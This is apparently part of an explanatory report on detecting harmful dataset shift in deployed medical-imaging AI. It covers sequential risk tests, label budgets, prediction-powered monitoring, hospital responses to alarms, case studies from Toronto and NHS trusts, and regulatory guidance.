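The guarantee against false alarms holds only if cases with small errors exceed the cutoff no more often than they did in the reference data. A new stain that made easy slides look difficult would violate this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations in their experiments, but a hospital could not check for them without labels.

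*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions on old and new data. The comparison shows whether the model is using its inputs differently, which can happen without a loss of accuracy. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a newer method called weighted conformal test martingales adapts to mild covariate shifts and detects harmful ones.

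### Testing whether errors have passed a tolerance

With labels, a monitor can test for harm directly. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the null hypothesis (the claim that stands until the evidence contradicts it) is that risk has risen by no more than the tolerance ε. Only a harmful shift can count against this hypothesis, whereas an ordinary shift test reacts to any change because its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed.

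Neither risk is known exactly. The monitor therefore calculates an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk, from a labelled sample, and a lower confidence bound L on the risk over all the new cases labelled so far. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

The gap must exceed the tolerance even under a favourable reading of the new data and an unfavourable reading of the old data.

Repeated checking causes false alarms here too, because an ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one check. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

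Their monitor uses a confidence sequence instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) defines this as a series of ranges, one computed after each observation, that all contain the true value with at least the stated probability. Staff can check the results after every new label and stop whenever they like. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

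The guarantee holds for covariate, prevalence and concept shifts, and for mixtures of them. The monitor could therefore detect errors caused by a new diagnostic guideline, which input-shift scores miss. But the labelled cases have to represent the cases the hospital cares about, so a sample of biopsied patients would not be enough.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that a visible change need not trigger the monitor if it does little harm. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10 percentage points and fed it distorted digits. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently trigger an alarm, but moving them sideways within the image did, even though the moved digits look the least damaged to a person.

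Another experiment added fog to everyday photographs. The network gave a list of possible answers for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the list left out the correct one. Only the thickest of three fog levels consistently caused harm beyond the 5-point tolerance.

Because L refers to the average risk since monitoring began, the method can be slow to detect a recent failure after a long good record. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its first 1,000 cases, and then a new scanner raises the error rate to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the running average does not pass the 15% threshold until about 330 more cases have arrived, even with no statistical uncertainty.

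If the hospital knows when the scanner changed, it can start a new test on that day. For changes at unknown times, Shekhar and Ramdas build one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest. They declare a change when the two ranges no longer overlap. This method has a weaker guarantee, because it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one. With an error level of 0.001 for each sequence, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 500 labelled cases.

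### How many labels does this take?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate. For n labelled cases and an error probability δ, the distance between the measured accuracy and its one-sided confidence bound is

w = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05. To get w down to 5 percentage points, the hospital needs

n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 labels

This covers a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Continuous checking needs a wider margin. Adapting a formula from Shekhar and Ramdas to right-or-wrong answers gives about 1,570 labels for the same w. At one minute per image, a pathologist would need 26 hours to label them instead of 10.

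Hoeffding's inequality gives wide bounds because they must hold whatever the true accuracy is. If accuracy is near 90%, the usual normal approximation puts the number of labels needed for a single check at about 100, but without the same guarantee for small samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variation in the data, which keep the guarantee and are often much tighter than Hoeffding's.

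The number of labels needed to trigger an alarm depends mostly on how bad the failure is. Suppose the measured error rate on the reference data is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm then triggers when the lower bound for the new data exceeds 17.5%. The table uses the two formulas above to estimate when that would typically happen if the error rate was already high when monitoring began.

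| True error rate on new images | Labels for one planned check | Labels with continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,400 | 6,460 |
| 22.5% | 600 | 1,570 |
| 30% | 96 | 240 |

A hospital could therefore detect a tripling of the error rate with a few hundred labels, but might need thousands to detect a doubling. If the error rate rose to 16%, the shift would be harmful by the hospital's definition, but this monitor would almost certainly never raise an alarm. A larger reference sample would bring U closer to 10%, so the monitor would miss fewer harmful shifts.

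Monitoring sensitivity would take far more labels, as in the earlier screening example, because only diseased cases count towards it.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Unlabelled images cost almost nothing, so it would help if they could replace some of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does this with a second model that supplies provisional labels. The deployed model's apparent error rate is the share of images on which it disagrees with the second model. The estimate is

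risk = η × (apparent error rate on unlabelled images) + (true error rate on labelled images − η × apparent error rate on the same labelled images)

The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. With η at 0, only the labels count.

Suppose η is 1 and the two models disagree on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, the deployed model is wrong on 15% but disagrees with the second model on only 11%. The provisional labels therefore understate the error rate by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%.

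The correction makes the estimate right on average, however inaccurate the second model is, because the two apparent error rates cancel out. The method then builds a confidence sequence around the estimate and raises an alarm by the same rule as before. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, with no assumption about the second model's accuracy.

The unlabelled images help more when apparent errors correlate more strongly with true ones. With 15 unlabelled images for every labelled one and the best choice of η, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the estimate by 23%, about as much as collecting 31% more labels would. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 60%, as much as having two and a half times as many labels would.

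The gains in the experiments were modest. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to everyday photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A label-free monitor had not raised an alarm by the end.

In another experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using labels alone did so at about step 530. A better second model shortened the delay. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of the five second models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

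These delays would be longer in a hospital that tolerated fewer false alarms, because the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of one. None of the experiments used medical images, although one monitored a language model that specialised in medical questions.

The extra predictions can also delay an alarm. A single error counts as 0 or 1, but with η at 1 the combined estimate can range from −1 to 2, and the confidence sequence has to allow for that wider range. The method raises an alarm sooner only if the second model reduces the variance enough to offset this. It uses past labels to adjust η over time, which limits the damage from a poor second model.

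The choice of second model matters most after a change of scanner. If the second model misreads the new images the same way as the deployed model, the two will agree on wrong answers and the apparent error rate will stay low. The labelled images will still correct the estimate, but the unlabelled ones will add little, and the hospital will need nearly as many labels as before.

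## What should a hospital do when an input shift alarm sounds?

When an input shift alarm sounds, a hospital should find out what changed and check the model's performance on a labelled sample. It should not retrain or withdraw the model because of the alarm alone, since the shift may be harmless.

### What an alarm is good for

Plotting the shift score daily shows roughly when a change began. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that an abrupt change, over days or weeks, may come from a new device, while a gradual one, over years, may come from changes in the population.

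Calculating the score for each scanner separately can also show where the change happened. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that finds its AI for detecting bleeding in the brain has become less accurate. The hospital traces the problem to one of its CT scanners and discovers that the decline followed a software upgrade on that machine.

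An alarm also helps staff decide when to label new cases. In a statement for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every model at least once a year and suggest that a relevant change in the inputs could trigger an earlier check. Their claim that data drift will make models worse over time is too strong, since the chest X-ray classifier monitored during COVID-19 kept its average AUC. But their advice doesn't depend on that claim, because a re-evaluation measures performance whether or not it has dropped.

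A hospital should recheck the AI for any planned change without waiting for an alarm. Brady and colleagues advise repeating the local validation whenever the AI software or equipment changes. A pathology laboratory can do this cheaply by rescanning archived slides with known diagnoses on the new scanner before using it for patients. A radiology department can't re-image its old patients, so it has to collect and label new cases.

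### The first checks

Suppose the laboratory validated its new scanner in this way and has used it for months without trouble, and then the monitor raises an alarm.

Staff should first save the images, the model's outputs and the scores, because monitoring systems may delete them after a few weeks. They should then check the metadata stored with each image for a new scanner, software version or protocol. They can also ask whether the laboratory has changed its stain supplier or started receiving slides from another clinic.

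Small changes to equipment can greatly affect an AI's output. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although nobody had changed the AI. A hospital that records software versions could find such a cause in minutes.

### Identifying the type of shift

If the metadata don't explain the alarm, a statistical method may narrow down the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues, who also developed the prediction alignment described earlier, propose one in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. It distinguishes a prevalence shift, a covariate shift and a mixture of the two, without labels for the new images:

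1. Run KS tests on the model's output probabilities and an MMD test on embeddings from a separate, general-purpose network. Continue if the combined result is significant.
2. Estimate the new disease prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has the same prevalence.
4. Compare the new embeddings with this adjusted reference set. If they no longer differ significantly, the cause is a prevalence shift.
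5. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs as well. If they differed before the adjustment but not after it, prevalence has also changed.

The method needs both kinds of test because they detect different shifts. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the embedding test detected every change in the mix of scanners or of men and women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts. The output tests were better at detecting prevalence shifts, but their average detection rate across all three types of shift was only 60%. Together, the tests detected nearly all the shifts.

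The general-purpose network had learned from unlabeled everyday photographs, yet it detected subtle covariate shifts better than the diagnostic model's own features did. Such features may track performance better, as described earlier, but they leave out details that can reveal a change.

In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified an average of 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts when given 500 images. It identified 75% of the cases in which prevalence and the proportion of women changed together.

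Most of these tests changed the proportions of scanners or patients already in the reference set. In one, the share of X-rays from a Philips scanner rose from 42% to 75%. The results may differ for a scanner that the reference set doesn't include.

A small rise in every score can also look like a rise in prevalence. In the earlier two-dimensional example, moving every image 0.2 units to the right changes the score distribution in nearly the same way as raising prevalence from 50% to 60%. The two resulting cumulative distributions never differ by more than about 0.02, which is too little for a KS test on 1,000 images to detect reliably. The method could therefore report a mixed shift when only the scanner had changed.

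This mistake matters because different shifts need different remedies. Correcting for prevalence when the scanner caused the shift can badly damage a model's calibration, and prediction alignment can do harm when prevalence has changed. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both are covariate shifts. Staff still need the metadata for that.

### Looking at outputs and labelling a sample

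Suppose the laboratory traces the alarm entirely to scanner B, which received a software update the previous Friday. The classifier used to flag 19% of slides from that scanner and now flags 30%. The share it flags from scanner A hasn't changed, and both scanners receive slides from the same clinics, so a sudden rise in cancer is an unlikely explanation.

The classifier's outputs suggest a problem but can't confirm it, so pathologists label a random sample of 600 new slides from scanner B without seeing those outputs. The sample must include slides that the classifier didn't flag, because any missed tumours will be among them.

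The laboratory had set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for a loss of sensitivity or specificity. The sample contains 90 slides with tumour and 510 without:

| Measure | Before the update | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 98% |
| Specificity | 94% | 82% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 510 healthy slides, the 95% interval for specificity is about 79% to 85%. Even the upper end is more than 5 points below the old figure, so the shift is harmful. But the AUC is the same, which suggests that the classifier still ranks slides well and needs a new threshold for scanner B. The laboratory should test that threshold on different slides from the ones it used to choose the threshold.

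Other results would call for other decisions:

| What the labelled sample shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| All measures are within tolerance | Keep the model and add the checked images to the reference set |
| Ranking is intact, but sensitivity, specificity or calibration is outside tolerance | Recalibrate the scores or change the threshold for the affected scanner |
| Ranking is worse | Stop using the model on that scanner until someone repairs the cause or retrains and revalidates the model |
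| The interval includes the tolerance limit | Label more images and have staff work without relying on the model |

Updating the reference set after a benign shift stops the same alarm from sounding every day. Doing so before checking labels would be dangerous, because the monitor would then treat a harmful shift as normal.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend assessing performance before investigating possible causes, which makes sense if labels are available. When they aren't, the hospital has to start with quick checks for causes, but these shouldn't delay labelling a sample if the alarm is large and the model guides urgent care.

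The hospital also needs a plan for the period when it does not know whether the model is safe. Brady and colleagues advise deciding beforehand whom to notify, what action to take and how the service will run during the investigation. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a sudden, severe drift in a diagnostic or triage system may justify temporarily suspending it. A small, gradual drift in a screening system might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

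### Acting on alarms in Toronto

The strongest case for acting on alarms comes from hospital records rather than images. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 features, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They ran an MMD test on the model's output probabilities to detect shifts.

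The test detected differences between age groups, between types of hospital and between patients admitted from different places. It also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). It did not detect two hospitals' adoption of a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, or differences between men and women.

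The detected shifts coincided with lower performance, sometimes only in certain groups. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. AUC also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change.

Moving a model from community to academic hospitals had mixed effects. For patients aged 65 or over, AUC fell by 0.05. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how well the model picks out the rare deaths, fell by 0.26. The alarm didn't show which groups or measures would get worse, so Subasri and colleagues needed the recorded deaths to find out.

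Whether a monitor detects a shift also depends on the period over which it compares data. A 14-day rolling window detected a significant shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but a comparison of the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data did not.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated a model that learned from new patients when the monitor detected a shift. This model outperformed one updated at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, a locked model. In the best configuration, the monitor tested 1,000 hospital stays at a significance level of 0.01, and the updates used the previous 60 days of data.

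The size of the gain is unclear. The paper reports an increase of 0.44 in AUC over the locked model. If that were an absolute change, the locked model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, and the updated model would have been almost perfect. The figure may be an error or use another scale. The researchers also seem to have chosen the update settings on the same months in which they measured the gain, which would inflate the result.

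Deaths within two weeks provide labels quickly, so the model could learn from recent patients, which a cancer-screening model could not do. Retraining also has risks, since longer training made the Toronto model forget earlier patterns, and adding data from community hospitals made it worse at academic ones. The study supports using alarms to time updates when fresh labels are available, but it gives little guidance on new scanners because it used no images.

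### A feasibility study in two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals could run a monitoring platform on their own computers and share only summary results. They processed 898 past chest X-rays at one British NHS trust and 564 at another, using two commercial AI products. Results took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard. The team included staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

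At the first trust, the input monitor flagged 78 X-rays as unusual. Most had a visible problem, such as poor positioning, an implant or an artefact. These flags could help staff improve image quality, but staff can learn little about drift from the number of flagged images. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so the monitor was bound to flag nearly 10% of them. They don't report how often the unflagged images had similar problems.

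A second monitor tracked how often each product reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. It gave three signals for one product and one for the other. Some may have been false, since each chart had a 5% chance of a false signal in each direction. At that rate, a product that reports 20 findings would produce about two false signals by chance.

Luis and colleagues also asked readers to accept or reject the AI's results over ten sessions. By their model, agreement with the AI at the second trust rose from about 70% to 83%. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or begun to defer to it. Brady and colleagues suggest using radiologists' reports as a substitute for correct labels, but this becomes unreliable if radiologists increasingly copy the AI. After an alarm, it is safer for experts to read the sample without seeing the AI's answers.

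Luis and colleagues lost the second trust's input and output data because the platform kept data for only 30 days. They also did not test any corrective action, so their study shows that such monitoring is technically feasible but not that it protects patients.

### What regulators ask for

A hospital can stop using a commercial model, but it usually can't retrain it. Rotalinti and colleagues note that emerging guidance makes manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring and managing drift after deployment. Regulators mostly check that manufacturers have suitable processes rather than monitor the models directly.

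In the United States, manufacturers can seek advance approval for certain updates through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final, nonbinding guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says a plan must list specific, verifiable changes, which can include making a model compatible with more kinds of input. A change outside the plan needs a new submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective.

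The FDA has been slower to settle what should happen after an alarm. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what should trigger a closer assessment and how organisations respond when performance declines, but stated that it was not guidance. In January 2025, the agency issued a broader draft on managing AI devices throughout their use. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made it a priority for the coming year.

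European Union medical device law requires manufacturers to keep AI devices safe and working as intended throughout their use. The AI Act adds continuous oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm also writes that devices hospitals build for their own use generally don't count as high-risk unless an outside assessment body has reviewed them.

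An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the new duties, the National Law Review reports. For AI in medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. Another firm, COBALT, points out that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation does not define "substantial". A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on the AI Act to force the maker of an existing product to investigate its alarms. It can instead use the purchase contract to require notice of software changes, access to scores and help with recalibration.

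### Alarm fatigue and missed harm

If most alarms are harmless, staff may begin to ignore them. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If pathologists labeled 600 images to check each alarm, at one minute per image, they would spend about 180 hours a year on false alarms.

Ignoring alarms can be far worse than spending time checking them. Suppose a laboratory uses its classifier on 500 slides a week and a shift raises the error rate from 10% to 30%. That adds 100 errors a week, or about 2,600 if the next annual check is six months away. If only one alarm in 20 revealed such a failure and each took 10 hours to check, checking all 20 would take 200 hours. Pathologists would catch some of the errors, but checking would still be worthwhile unless they caught nearly all.

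The laboratory can avoid most of the labelling by checking the metadata and outputs first, which might take 15 minutes per alarm. It would label a sample only if those checks found a plausible cause of harm or if the next day's independent batch also raised an alarm. False alarms would occur on two consecutive days only about once a year, so the second rule would add little work. For a model used in emergencies, a day's delay might be too long, and one large alarm should be enough to start labelling.

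This approach would still miss harmful changes that don't affect the images, such as a new diagnostic guideline. A sample of 600 could also be too small to detect small losses in performance. The hospital therefore needs to label some randomly chosen cases on a fixed schedule, even when no alarm has sounded.
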